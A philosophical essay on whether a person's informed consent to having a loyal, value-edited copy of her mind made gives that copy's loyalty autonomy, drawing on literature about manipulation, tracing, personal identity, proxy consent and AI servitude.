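# Does an original mind's consent make its loyal copy autonomous?

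## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

Personal autonomy is self-government, which means acting on motives that are one's own and not simply imposed by someone else. Philosophers who write about it mostly assume that each person has one past, which nobody else shares. Copying a mind would cast doubt on that assumption, because the copy would remember decisions made before it was running. If one of those decisions was to make the copy loyal, it would be hard to say who chose the loyalty.

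Suppose that Ines has more projects than she has time for. On Monday, well informed and after some thought, she decides that a copy of her mind should be made to serve her projects. On Tuesday technicians scan her brain and store a record of her psychology in a file. On Wednesday, while Ines gets on with her week, they change the file so that any mind started from it will want to serve those projects. On Thursday they start a mind from the changed file. It has Ines's character and memories, it wants to work for her, and when it wonders why, it remembers Monday's decision. Ines is the original, and the mind started on Thursday is the copy. Her informed approval on Monday is the endorsement, and the change on Wednesday is the loyalty edit.

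Did the copy, as a self-governing agent, acquire its loyalty partly through Monday's decision, or was that decision only part of what other people did to it? If the decision is part of the copy's own history, its loyalty resembles a vow it once took. If not, Ines and her technicians have made a servant and given it a memory that makes its service feel chosen.

Nobody can yet do this to Ines. Digital duplicates do exist, and *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital duplicate as an AI model designed to emulate a real person, reproducing aspects or signs of that person's psychology and style. Copying a whole mind would be far harder, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) says even digital minds in general "remain, for now, largely hypothetical".

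No published work seems to argue the question about Ines's copy at length. The relevant arguments come from writing on autonomy, manipulation, personal identity and self-binding. Nearly all of that writing is about individuals who each live one life, and some of its arguments fail when extended to a copy.

### What it is to be autonomous

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised August 2025) separates autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether anything stops a person from acting as she wants, while autonomy concerns whether the wants themselves are independent and authentically hers. The copy could be entirely free. If Ines let it go wherever it liked, it would stay and work, because that is what it wants to do. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines AI servants that could likewise leave at any point but never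 will, because they want to serve. He argues that their makers would still impair their autonomy.

Accounts of autonomy usually combine competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, with authenticity conditions, which concern whether a person's motives are her own. A copy made by a good scan would meet the competency conditions, since it would reason as well as Ines does. The doubt is about whether its loyalty is authentic. A person can be autonomous in general and still lack autonomy in one part of her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of smokers who cannot control their smoking. So the copy may well govern itself when it picks a novel or quarrels about politics, even if it does not govern itself in being loyal.

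Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of what makes a motive one's own. People have desires about their desires. Someone may crave a cigarette, for example, and wish that the craving would not move her. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her and stands behind it wholeheartedly. His theory is procedural, which means that whether a motive is a person's own depends on how she formed it or how she regards it on reflection, not on what it is a motive for. On such a theory, a monk who has thought his vocation through can be autonomous in his obedience.

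Some writers hold that autonomy also requires substantive independence, so that a person whose choices others severely constrain is not autonomous, however voluntarily she entered that position. Critics usually object that these writers reserve the word for ways of life they approve of. On a strong version of the view, Ines's copy is not autonomous, because devotion to another person's projects is the wrong sort of motive for self-government, and no decision on Monday could change that. The question stays open for procedural theorists, who allow that loyalty can be self-chosen.

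In *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, Walsh (2023) argues for the permissive view that an agent may choose deference, or even submission, as long as there is enough competence and authorisation when the deference begins, as it continues, or at both times. For an ordinary person, it seldom matters which time we consider, because the same person does the authorising throughout. The copy's deference begins with Ines's decision on Monday, but the copy can do nothing to continue it until Thursday, and the dispute is about whether the same agent is acting on both days.

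### Ann and Beth

Frankfurt's test considers only the person's current state of mind. The standard reason for thinking this insufficient is a thought experiment by Alfred Mele. Ann is a hugely industrious academic who, we can suppose, became so by her own efforts, in the way people ordinarily form a character. Her colleague Beth is thriving but values many things above work. In Bales's retelling, their dean hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin in the relevant respects. In Mele's own version, which McKenna (2012) quotes in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, the dean first tries ordinary persuasion. When that fails, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and brainwashers to instil her hierarchy of values in Beth and eradicate whatever competes with it. Neither woman knows this has happened. Beth had formed her old values over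 years of careful reflection, but when she now reflects on her new life, she approves of it as fully as Ann approves of hers.

Ann seems autonomous in her devotion to work, and Beth does not. But any test based only on their present minds must give the same result for both, because those minds are alike in the relevant respects. If only Ann is autonomous, then autonomy depends on something besides the present mind, and the obvious candidate is how each woman came to be as she is. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, accepts this reasoning. Philosophers who accept it add a historical condition to their theory, which says that a motive is one's own only if it came about in the right way, or at least not in the wrong way. McKenna compares the idea to sunburn. Two burns can look the same, but only one caused by the sun is a sunburn.

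For copies, it matters whether a motive must be acquired "in the right way" or only "not in the wrong way". McKenna's example of a positive condition comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who require, roughly, that the agent at some earlier time took responsibility for the sources of her action. Mele's condition is negative, requiring only that the agent did not acquire the motive by a route that bypassed her capacity to assess it and left her unable in practice to give it up. Counted from its own first moment, the copy on Thursday morning has no history, so it fails a positive condition unless Ines's past counts as its own. It may meet a negative condition, depending on whether the edit bypassed anyone's capacity to assess the motive.

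One way to resist the argument from the twins is to deny that they differ in autonomy. Frankfurt took this line about moral responsibility, arguing that if a manipulator gives a person a whole new character, that person is responsible for the conduct it leads to, because responsibility depends on what we are rather than how we came to be that way. Another way is to look for some present difference between the twins. According to Weimer, David Shoemaker suggests that a victim of mind control cannot reflect critically on the implanted motives or change them. Weimer replies that the controller need not take that ability away. He can make the new values so central to the victim's identity that she judges everything else by them and seldom thinks to question them. A skilful loyalty edit could work the same way, which is a reason not to give much weight to the copy's sincere approval of its loyalty.

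Ines's copy differs from Beth, though, in what it remembers. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, retells a harsher case of Mele's, in which psychologists replace a kind woman's values with a cruel man's while she sleeps. They leave her memory intact, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour. The copy's memory is intact too, but it finds nothing surprising, because it remembers weighing up the edit and deciding to have it. That memory is accurate at least in that somebody with the copy's memories and character did decide. A closer comparison would be a Beth who had asked the dean for the hypnosis, and it would be much less certain that she had lost her autonomy. The copy differs from that Beth because the person who asked is still at home, working on her projects, without the edit.

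### Autonomy, responsibility and consent

Much of the literature on Ann and Beth is about whether manipulated people are to blame for what they do, and authors move rather freely from that question to autonomy. McKenna treats autonomy as part of the freedom that responsibility requires, though he says he does so only for convenience. For Ines's copy, autonomy, responsibility and consent have to be kept separate.

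A person is morally responsible for an action, in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, when her relation to it makes it proper to hold her accountable. She can be autonomous without being responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that a person may govern herself yet be unable to tell right from wrong, and so do wrong without being to blame. Responsibility without autonomy also seems possible. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, considers a Beth whom manipulators have made into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then injures someone out of malice, Talbert argues, blame is a reasonable response, because her act expresses real ill will and she treats her desires as reasons for acting. It makes no difference to her victim where the ill will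 came from. One could grant Talbert this and still deny that Beth governs herself in having those values. Likewise, if the copy forges a signature on Friday to help one of Ines's projects, people may be right to blame it, but that would not show that its loyalty is its own.

Consent is permission, given at a particular time, for somebody to do what would otherwise wrong the person consenting. A person who is autonomous with respect to a motive can later stop being so. Weimer discusses another of Mele's examples, in which Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study addiction from the inside. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she ought to get rid of the desire, but by then she cannot. Nobody deceived or forced her, and the decision was her own, but Mele says she is plainly not autonomous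 in continuing to have the desire.

Alice's case shows that a free and informed choice at the start does not guarantee autonomy afterwards, even when it is clear who made the choice. So even if Monday's decision were fully the copy's own, a copy that came to regret its loyalty but could not lose it would be in Alice's position. Weimer, following Mele, therefore distinguishes between developing a motive autonomously, possessing it autonomously over time, and acting on it autonomously. The argument over Monday's decision is mainly about whether the copy developed its loyalty autonomously.

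Autonomy does not require consent either. No one consents to the upbringing that forms her first values, yet any plausible standard of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous. So the copy might be autonomous even if Ines had no authority to consent on its behalf. And her consent might mean that the technicians did not wrong her, but that would be no evidence about whether the copy governs itself.

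### Continuity and branching

Psychological continuity links the copy to Monday. It consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The chains need to overlap because direct links fade. A woman of eighty may remember nothing of being eight, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being eight. Van Cleave, in *Personal identity*, presents psychological continuity as John Locke's answer to the question of what makes someone the same person over time. The copy has many such links to Ines, since the scan carried over nearly everything. The loyalty edit breaks a few of them, and a large enough edit would break so many that it would be doubtful whether anyone had survived it. McKenna sets this problem aside for ordinary manipulation cases by assuming that the victim before the manipulation and the victim after it are sufficiently connected. This is harder to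 assume for a copy, because the edit is only part of what separates Monday from Thursday.

The other part is branching, which happens when two or more later minds are each psychologically continuous with one earlier mind. On Thursday, both Ines, who went home after the scan, and the copy remember deciding on Monday. They are different people, since one can be asleep while the other works. If each of them were the person who decided on Monday, they would be the same person as each other, and they are not. Philosophers disagree about which claim to give up, and some of their accounts allow that the copy was there on Monday after all. Others doubt that identity is the right thing to ask about. *The Just Soul* (2014) adopts Derek Parfit's view that personal identity is not what matters in morality. Philosophers who hold this view tend to rely instead on physical, psychological or narrative continuity,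 which can hold between one earlier person and several later ones. *The Just Soul* argues that whoever gives up identity should give up continuity too. So the many links between Ines and her copy do not by themselves make Monday's decision the copy's own.

### Where the positions divide

There are three positions on Ines's copy. The first is that the original's choice counts as the copy's own. The copy inherits Monday's choice along with everything else, so its loyalty is self-chosen in the way that a kept resolution is. The second is that Ines made the choice and the copy has to live with it, so the copy's memory of deciding is a memory of what another person did. The third rejects both and holds that whether the copy's loyalty is autonomous depends on the copy's own mind, whatever its past. Frankfurt's theory leads most directly to this third position. John Christman's later test, which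 requires that the agent be able to reflect on how a motive arose without feeling alienated from it, leads to a similar one.

Which of these is most plausible depends on three questions. The first is whether the copy shares Ines's past, so that it can truly say it decided something on Monday. The second is whether people's power to bind their later selves, as a drinker does when she hands over her car keys at the start of the evening, extends to their copies. The third is what exactly Ines agreed to, and when the technicians added the loyalty. They could have edited Ines before the scan, or waited until the copy was awake.

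## The view that the original's choice counts as the copy's own

If someone asks the copy on Thursday why it works for Ines, it can answer, "Because I decided to." People who take the first position think this answer is true, or near enough to the truth to make the loyalty the copy's own. Nobody seems to have defended the position for copies. But philosophers have written a good deal about people who tamper with their own minds, and a defender could build an argument from that work:

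1. A motive that someone freely and knowingly gives herself is her own.
2. For this purpose, a later mind counts as "herself" if it is psychologically continuous with the mind that chose.
3. The copy is psychologically continuous with Ines as she was on Monday, when she freely and knowingly chose its loyalty.
4. So the copy's loyalty is its own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject at least one of them. Those who think Ines chose and the copy only lives with the result reject premise 2. They think being continuous with Ines does not make her decisions the copy's own, especially while she is still making new ones. Those who think the copy's autonomy depends on its own mind reject premise 1. Some, like Talbert on responsibility, think it hardly matters how someone acquired a motive. Others think people can give themselves motives that later stop being their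 own, as Alice did with her addiction. Premise 3 is also open to doubt, because the loyalty edit may break the continuity, or Ines may not have understood what she was choosing.

### Jill and the china shop

The best support for premise 1 comes from cases of self-manipulation. Matheson (2023), in *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, borrows one from Matt King. Jill takes a pill, knowing that about a minute later it will put her into a zombie-like state in which she flails her arms. She walks into a china shop, the pill takes effect, and she smashes everything. By then she cannot stop herself, yet she seems responsible for the damage. Matheson uses "standard account" for the view that people who freely and knowingly manipulate themselves always remain fully responsible for what they then do. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents*, leaves room for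 such cases, since on his theory manipulation excuses people only if they did not consent to it and are not responsible for it.

One explanation of Jill's responsibility is tracing, in which a person is responsible for a later act because of an earlier free act that foreseeably led to it. Jill could not control her arms in the shop, but a minute earlier she could control whether she took the pill. The stock example is drunk driving. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home because his reflexes are too impaired for him to avoid it. He is responsible because he could control whether he got drunk and knew, or should have known, what might come of it. Tracing requires both conditions. If Dan could not have expected the drinks to affect his driving, tracing the accident back to the party would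 not show that he was at fault.

A loyalty edit gives the copy a lasting motive, so it has more in common with another case that Fischer and Tognazzini discuss, which they take from Manuel Vargas. At fifteen, Jeff notices that boys who behave like jerks do well with girls, and he sets out to become one. He succeeds, and by middle age he is a rude and unreflective manager. When he has to lay off some long-serving employees, he does it despicably. Vargas thinks that Jeff is responsible for how he did it, but that tracing cannot explain why, since no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that it is enough that he could have foreseen that, with the character he was giving himself, he would some day treat some people badly.

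Applied to the copy, tracing would lead from its work on Thursday back through the edit and the scan to Monday, when Ines had control and knew in general terms what she was choosing. She could not have known that on Friday the copy would miss a concert to finish one of her grant applications, but by Fischer and Tognazzini's standard she did not need to, as long as she could foresee that it would put her projects ahead of other things it enjoys. So Monday's decision meets both of their conditions. But tracing presupposes that the later agent performed the earlier act. We can trace the accident back to the party and blame Dan because he did the drinking. If a stranger had spiked his lemonade, tracing would lead to the stranger and excuse Dan. In the copy's case it leads to Ines, and tracing alone cannot settle whether she stands to the copy as Dan the drinker stands to Dan the driver, or as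 the stranger stands to Dan.

King explains Jill's responsibility differently. According to Matheson, King holds that taking the pill and smashing the china are parts of a single action that takes a minute to complete. When a commando plants a bomb on a bridge to destroy it, his action does not end until the bomb goes off. On this view, making a loyal copy would be one action that begins with Monday's decision, continues through the technicians' work and ends when a loyal mind wakes on Thursday. The copy might then say that it is finishing something it began. But the bridge is also there when the commando's action ends, and it is not the agent of that action. King's account leaves open whether the copy is a late stage of the agent, like Jill in the shop, or only what Ines's action affects, like the bridge.

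Matheson objects more generally that King owes an explanation of what makes several doings one action. In his example, Bernie drinks until he blacks out and then runs somebody over. King would have to explain why the driving is part of one long action that started with the drinking, and not a new act by a drunken man. The copy's defender has a better answer than Bernie's would. Bernie did not drink in order to run anyone over, whereas Ines made her decision so that the copy would work on her projects, and the copy remembers this plan and is now carrying it out.

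*In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer 2016) summarises another of King's arguments, that recklessness or negligence fully explains the agent's responsibility in the cases for which people invoke tracing. Dan's fault would then lie entirely in what he did at the party. If so, a copy could share responsibility for the consequences of what Ines did on Monday only if it shared in doing it. So on each of these accounts, the defence of the copy's autonomy depends on premise 2.

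### Whether continuity is the right link

A defender of premise 2 needs a reason to think that psychological continuity makes an earlier decision one's own. *The practical importance of personal identity*, which generalises Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters in survival, offers one. Ordinarily, a person can get only herself to act simply by deciding. The paper proposes that this direct control, exercised through the will, explains why people have a special concern and responsibility for themselves, and that thought experiments about replication seem to show that direct control is possible without identity. This fits the copy quite well. If Ines decides on Monday to write a letter on Thursday, nobody has to pass the instruction on, because both she and the copy will wake up on Thursday already intending to write it.

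However, the loyalty edit does not fit this account. If Ines had trusted her will to carry over to the copy without help, she could have resolved on Monday to spend the next year on her projects, and an unedited copy would have woken with that resolution. She ordered the edit so that the copy's loyalty would not depend on the resolution lasting. To the extent that the loyalty comes from the technicians' work rather than Ines's intention, direct control does not explain why it should belong to the copy.

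Mele's "minutelings" are close to the copy's situation. In his thought experiment, scientists grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one the complete psychological profile of an actual person, with apparent memories that match that person's real ones. Each minuteling lives for no more than a minute. Mele believes that the minuteling and the person it resembles are two people, but he mentions the alternative that they are one person in two places when the minuteling wakes. In that case, the minuteling's first action took place long before it woke. The copy's defender could say the same about Monday, or could say that continuity without identity is enough to make the original's choice the copy's own, which philosophers dispute chiefly because of branching. Even if continuity is enough when it branches, a story that involves no copying raises a problem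 for premise 2.

### Tracy's machine

Matheson tells the story of Tracy, who at twenty-five is a nasty person and a skilled neuroscientist. She wants to kill George for getting a job she expected to get, but not until he has a family and a career to lose. Afraid that she may change her mind, she builds a machine that will give her an irresistible, subconscious desire to kill him if she has not done it within fifty years. Then she erases her memory of building it, and accidentally erases the grudge too. Over the next ten years she meets kind people and gradually becomes kind herself. She runs into George, and they fall in love, marry and have children. When she is seventy-five and has long been unable to think of harming him, the machine switches on and she kills him.

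On the standard account, Tracy at seventy-five is fully responsible because her act traces back to the building of the machine, whose result she intended. On King's explanation, her action lasted fifty years, like a bombing with a very slow fuse. Matheson finds this implausible. He agrees that Tracy at twenty-five is fully responsible for George's death, but thinks Tracy at seventy-five has at least a partial excuse. It is only partial because she still seems more responsible than Tony, an equally gentle man who commits a murder after strangers implant an irresistible desire in him. Tony seems not to be responsible at all.

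Matheson argues that the old woman is the same person as her younger self on both leading theories of identity. She is the same living animal, and she is psychologically continuous with her younger self even though none of her earlier character is left. If she were a different person, manipulated by a stranger as Tony was, nothing would explain why she seems more responsible than he does.

Matheson also considers the suggestion that if we properly imagined Tracy's point of view, we would see that she would surely feel guilty, and that her guilt would be a sign that she is responsible. He answers that she may be feeling agent-regret, as Bernard Williams's lorry driver does after killing somebody through no fault of his own. Or she may feel guilt that reflects well on her but that she does not deserve. Tony would feel much the same. Matheson also thinks that learning who had built the machine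 would not make Tracy feel that the killing was any more her own. She would be shocked to discover another link to the crime, but the builder would still seem like another person.

Matheson calls the young and the old Tracy "practically distinct" selves. They are one person, but they differ so much in character and attitudes that, for purposes such as blame, it is as if one individual had manipulated another. He suggests that defenders of tracing and of extended action might restrict their theories to cases in which the earlier and later selves are not practically distinct. Someone defending the copy's autonomy would have to do something similar. The young Tracy freely and knowingly gave herself the desire, and the old Tracy is psychologically continuous with her. If the desire is still not fully the old Tracy's own, premise 2 must require a closer link than psychological continuity.

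Matheson thinks that resentment and indignation no longer fit Tracy. Such feelings are about the person as well as the deed, and they attribute to her the cares and values that made the deed an insult. Tracy no longer has those cares and values. Continuing to despise a slovenly roommate who has become tidy would be a similar mistake. But duties to repair a wrong do not depend in this way on what the wrongdoer is now like, and they can outlast a change of character. Tracy need not reform, since she already has, but Matheson holds that she still owes an apology she has never made for the plan she formed at twenty-five. Some would object that an apology expresses guilt, and that nobody can owe a feeling that does not fit them. Matheson answers that people sometimes have admirable reasons to express a feeling even when it does not fit.

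### Inheritance by degrees

On Thursday the copy is much more like Monday's Ines than the old Tracy is like the young one. It remembers the decision and the reasons for it, whereas Tracy had those memories erased. Only three days have passed, and for most of that time nobody was awake, so nobody's character could change. Jill's character likewise stays the same between the pill and the shop.

The number of days doesn't matter, though. If the technicians stored the edited file and started it fifty years later, the copy's character and attitudes would be just as close to those behind Monday's decision as they are on Thursday. By then Ines might have changed as much as Tracy did and come to see the whole scheme as a young woman's vanity. If character and attitudes settle the matter, the copy would then have a better claim than Ines to the decision she made.

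But the loyalty edit changes what the copy cares about, and that kind of change makes two selves distinct for practical purposes. On Monday Ines wanted her projects to succeed, but she also wanted to see her friends and perhaps to do something quite different one day. An edit that left only the first wish could separate the copy from her more than ten ordinary years would.

A defender can reply that Ines chose this distance, while Tracy drifted into hers. If a timid woman sets out to become brave and succeeds, it would be odd to say that her courage is less her own the more thoroughly she succeeds. This seems right, but the woman lives through the change and can stop halfway if she dislikes what she is becoming, whereas the copy wakes when the change is complete. Ines's choice should count for something, but it cannot make up for all of the distance. Otherwise she could order a copy with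 none of her values and still claim that it had chosen what it was.

Khoury and Matheson (2018), in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, offer a finer measure of distance. They separate psychological continuity from connectedness, which counts only direct psychological links and so comes in degrees. In their example, Leon is a ruthless conquistador who, at thirty, massacres the people of an island. The island's water lets him live for centuries, and at 530 he is a saint. He is continuous with the conquistador, but none of the mental states that led to the massacre survive in him, and they argue that he is no longer to blame for it.

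On their view, blame for a past act depends on how far the later individual is connected, in the relevant respects, with the one who acted. All of the blame remains if the connection is full, and none remains if there is no relevant connection. They do not say how steeply blame falls as the connection weakens, and they allow for a sudden drop, for instance after a moral awakening. They discuss blame within a single life and set aside whether someone must be identical with the wrongdoer to be blameworthy. If identity is not necessary, their principle can extend to copies. An unedited copy would be as much to blame as Ines for anything she did before the scan, and the loyalty edit would cause a sudden drop in the copy's blame on Wednesday.

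How much the edit weakens the copy's claim to have chosen its loyalty depends on what the technicians change. The connections that matter are those to the mental states behind the decision. Monday's decision came from Ines's belief that her projects are worth doing and her judgement that a loyal copy would be a good way to do them. An edit that strengthens the copy's attachment to the projects and weakens its competing wishes keeps both. But if the edit makes the copy want whatever Ines wants, the copy serves the projects because they are hers, and if she gave them up on Saturday, it would too. This copy remembers the reasons for its loyalty but no longer acts on them, so its claim is weaker.

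Premise 2 could then say that a later mind inherits an earlier choice to the extent that it is connected, in the relevant respects, with the mind that made it. The conclusion would become that the copy's loyalty is its own to that extent. This is easier to defend than the original argument, but it means that the copy's claim to have chosen its loyalty can weaken. Over twenty years the copy will make friends and form its own opinions, and Monday's reasons may fade while the edit holds the loyalty in place. The copy may end up where Tracy was at seventy-five, with a motive that its own character would never have chosen, even though nobody has done anything further to it.

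The view Clarke defends in *Still Guilty* counts against the idea that inheritance can come in degrees. On this view, anyone who is blameworthy for something always remains so, even after losing every psychological state that lay behind it. If guilt stays with the person who did the deed, however much she changes, then the copy has either all of Monday's decision or none of it, depending on whether it was there on Monday.

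Ordinary opinion seems closer to Khoury and Matheson's view. In *Statutes of limitations and personal identity*, Mott reports five studies in which people judged legal punishment and moral criticism less appropriate as an offence receded into the past, partly because they judged the offender less psychologically connected to the person who committed it. This is some evidence that the degree view describes how people blame one another. It is weaker evidence that they are right to do so, and judgements about old offences may not be a good guide to minds that technicians have copied and edited.

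### Whether the result carries over to autonomy

Jill and Tracy are examples about responsibility, but the argument about the copy concerns autonomy. In *Responsibility and Autonomy*, Fischer (2010) thinks that philosophers often slide from claims about one to claims about the other. He points out that Frankfurt first described how people stand behind their desires to explain responsibility, and later used the same idea to describe a person's true self. Fischer calls this "mission creep". He holds that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient, because an autonomous person must also be guided from within. According to the abstract of Fischer's *What Moral Responsibility is Not*, both require people to identify with the sources of their actions, but autonomy requires a more robust identification.

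Someone can be responsible for an act without being fully autonomous in it. A man who knows he ought to go home but stays for another drink is responsible for staying, but he is not governing himself well. So even if the copy were fully responsible for being loyal, its loyalty might not be autonomous. If Fischer is right that autonomy requires responsibility, though, a copy that was not responsible for its loyalty could not be autonomous in it. His claim would be false if some people govern themselves but cannot tell right from wrong, and so are not responsible for what they do.

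The examples that support premise 1 are especially weak evidence about autonomy. Jill is responsible for the broken china, but she was not governing her arms. Philosophers use tracing to explain how people can be accountable for what they did when they were out of control, so a successful trace does not show that they were in control.

Tracy owes an apology for a killing that she could not help and her whole character opposed. Other kinds of obligation can remain even when a person is further removed from the act. Khoury and Matheson allow that Leon at 530 may owe his victims compensation if he benefited from the massacre, although he is no longer to blame for it. Sebo (2015), in *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, argues that people can be complicit in a past act, criticisable for it or liable for it without being the same agent who performed it. If Ines had stolen the money for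 the scan, the copy might well owe something to the person she robbed. But one can owe repair for a state that one does not govern, so the kinds of responsibility that most easily apply to the copy are the weakest evidence about whether its loyalty is its own.

Part of premise 1 does hold for autonomy. Alice developed her craving for heroin autonomously, because she freely and knowingly gave it to herself. So the first position can establish at most that the copy developed its loyalty autonomously, to the extent that the copy is connected with Monday's Ines.

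Monday's decision may still affect how we regard the copy's present deference. Fischer suggests that people act autonomously only if they act in a way they themselves think defensible. He leaves open whether a "deferential housewife" who thinks it right to take her cues from her husband is autonomous when she defers to him, but he doubts that she would be autonomous if she stood up for herself while believing that she ought not to. Similarly, if the copy believes that it ought to help Ines and refuses in a fit of temper, its refusal would be no more self-governed than its help. One reason to hesitate over the housewife is that she may never have considered living differently. Monday's Ines did consider the alternatives, and to the extent that the copy inherits her decision, it has a better claim than the housewife to have chosen its deference.

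### What Ines cannot pass on

The copy cannot inherit more autonomy from Monday's decision than the decision had. Fischer and Tognazzini's conditions for tracing apply to the person who acts at the earlier time, and the conditions for anything the copy gets from Ines should likewise apply to Ines when she decided. Suppose that her investors had threatened to ruin her unless she gave them a loyal copy, or that the technicians had told her the edit would wear off in a month. The copy would remember deciding just as vividly, but Ines would have decided under threat or on false information.

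Autonomy should probably require more knowledge on Monday than blame does. Vargas suggests changing Jeff's story so that the boy thinks of himself as becoming cool and does not notice the bad side of what he is doing. Fischer and Tognazzini answer that he should still have expected to treat people badly as a result. That may be enough to blame him. But suppose Ines thought the edit would give the copy some extra enthusiasm, and never considered that it would also stop the copy from wanting anything else for long. If she should have known, we can blame her for carelessness, but we cannot say she chose what she failed to notice, so the copy cannot inherit that choice from her.

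The problem gets worse when a copy is itself copied. Suppose the first copy has too much to do and decides to have itself copied, so that a second copy can serve Ines as well. The second copy remembers two decisions to be loyal. But by the time the first copy made the later decision, technicians had already edited it to care about Ines's projects above all, so that decision gives the second copy's loyalty no authority unless the first copy's loyalty was already autonomous. The second copy therefore has to rely on the original's decision on Monday, and it may be further removed from that decision than the first copy was.

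The copy may be able to add to what it inherits. Khoury and Matheson note that blameworthiness could in principle increase over time as well as diminish, and perhaps ownership of a motive could too. If the copy thought about its loyalty for a year, was really able to give it up, and kept it, the loyalty might become more fully its own than Ines's decision could have made it. But that increase would come from the copy's year of reflection, not from what happened on Monday.

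## The view that the choice was made by someone else

People who take the second position think the copy is wrong to say "Because I decided to." Ines decided, and the copy clearly remembers her doing so. They argue that a person has agreed to something only if they agreed to it themselves. Ines agreed on Monday, but the copy did not exist until Thursday, so when it wakes it has not yet agreed to anything.

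### Remembering an agreement

The argument works even if the copy's memory is accurate. Suppose that Ines also signed a lease on Monday. The copy remembers reading the clauses and haggling over the deposit, but when the rent is late, the landlord will write to Ines. The copy's memory is good evidence that somebody signed, and even of what she was thinking, but it does not make the copy a tenant. The example is not decisive, because a landlord with one flat wants one tenant, and a law written for copies might hold either Ines or the copy to the lease. Still, the memory alone does not settle who made the agreement.

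A further difficulty is that people can ordinarily waive only their own complaints. Ines could let the technicians scan her brain, since a scan without her permission would have wronged her. But the loyalty edit didn't change her own desires. If it wronged anyone, it wronged the mind that woke up with altered desires, and on the second position Ines could no more waive that mind's complaint than she could let a surgeon operate on her sister. She also stood to gain. One reason to respect people's consent to hard bargains is that they will have to live with the result, but Ines would stay at home on Thursday while the copy lived with it.

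Sometimes one person may consent for another. A mother who agrees to an operation on her three-year-old son makes it permissible. The son may be grateful, but at thirty he will still say that his mother decided. Her consent justified the operation without making it his choice. Guardians are also supposed to decide for the good of the person in their care, whereas Ines wanted the copy for her own projects. She is more like a parent in Chomanski's *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023), who raises a child to be a concert pianist in such a way that the child cannot easily choose any other life. Chomanski thinks this may be wrong, though not a matter for the criminal law.

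Correctly predicting that someone will agree is not the same as getting their agreement. This holds even if, as a defender of the first position may say, Ines was better placed than any guardian because she knew that the copy would want what she wanted. Her prediction is also doubtful, because Monday's plan would leave one of them at home and the other at work, and an unedited copy might have liked the plan less once it knew which one it was. If Ines had been certain of its answer, she could have started it unedited and asked.

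Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a related problem in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. They imagine a company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, from scans of thousands of volunteers, then reshapes her until she has the values the company wants. They doubt that Emma's consent could justify this, because of a "start-up problem": she would have to consent before going through the process that produces her consent. They add that her consent at one stage would not guarantee her consent at a later one, since the process changes her so much. They also think the evidence of consent should be stronger when a treatment does not mainly benefit the one who undergoes it, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger.

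If the copy is a different person from Ines, her decision two days before the edit doesn't solve the start-up problem, because the consent came from the wrong person. Emma's volunteers also agreed to their scans beforehand, but when Bradley and Saad ask about consent, they look for Emma's rather than the volunteers'. The comparison is limited because Emma begins as a kind of average of thousands of people, none of whom matches her as closely as Ines matches her copy.

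### Desires that come from someone else

Autonomy does not require consent, so supporters of the second position also need to show that the copy got its loyalty in a way that impairs self-government. Bales's argument about AI servants may help them. The servants he imagines are about as intelligent as people, enjoy their work, and have only desires connected with serving. He thinks both what they want and how they came to want it impair their autonomy.

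The servant's desires are wholly derivative. He wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Someone who always finds out what another person wants and then provides it hardly seems to govern himself. Bales compares the servant to Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who is much like Fischer's housewife. Unlike the servant, even she must have some wishes of her own. Bales thinks she lacks self-respect because she does not respond properly to her own value, and that the servant lacks it more completely.

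Bales can object to how the servants acquired their desires only if he can tell illegitimate influences from ordinary ones. Physics, biology and parents have shaped everybody, so if all outside causes were illegitimate, nobody would be autonomous. But some outside causes, such as hypnosis, do undermine autonomy. He considers two accounts of the difference.

On the account he takes from Mele, an influence is illegitimate if it compels someone to have a desire, and a maker does this by giving a mind a desire it can't in practice shed. Humans may be born with unsheddable desires too, such as for food and warmth, but we also have many desires we can give up or developed for ourselves. The servants have only their desire to serve and nothing in them that might turn them against it. The account applies to any unsheddable desire, servile or not. If Ines's technicians had made the copy unable to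 stop loving the cello, they would have compelled that desire too.

Bales prefers the view that an influence is illegitimate when it disrespects the person's agency. The laws of physics cannot be disrespectful, and a designer does not have to be. He doubts that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him, and he suspects that a maker can preserve a creature's autonomy by choosing its goals for the sake of its flourishing and letting it decide how to pursue them. But on his account it is disrespectful to direct someone's agency toward our own wishes, as if the person were a tool, and more so if the dependence runs only one way. It is also disrespectful to make someone who will lack self-respect.

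Bales is writing about AIs that want only to serve, and he allows that makers can ensure that a mind serves people to some extent without impairing its autonomy. Ines's copy has other interests, so his argument would cast doubt only on whether its loyalty is autonomous, and on Mele's account only if the copy cannot give up that loyalty. Ines made the copy because she had more projects than time, and that motive looks bad by the standard of respect.

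If the copy is a continuation of Ines, as the first position holds, she could still disrespect it, since people can fail to respect themselves, as the deferential wife does. But her projects would also be the copy's, so its stronger attachment to them looks like the sacrifice of a woman who gives up her evenings to finish a novel. That woman is not a tool of somebody else's wishes, because the novel is her own.

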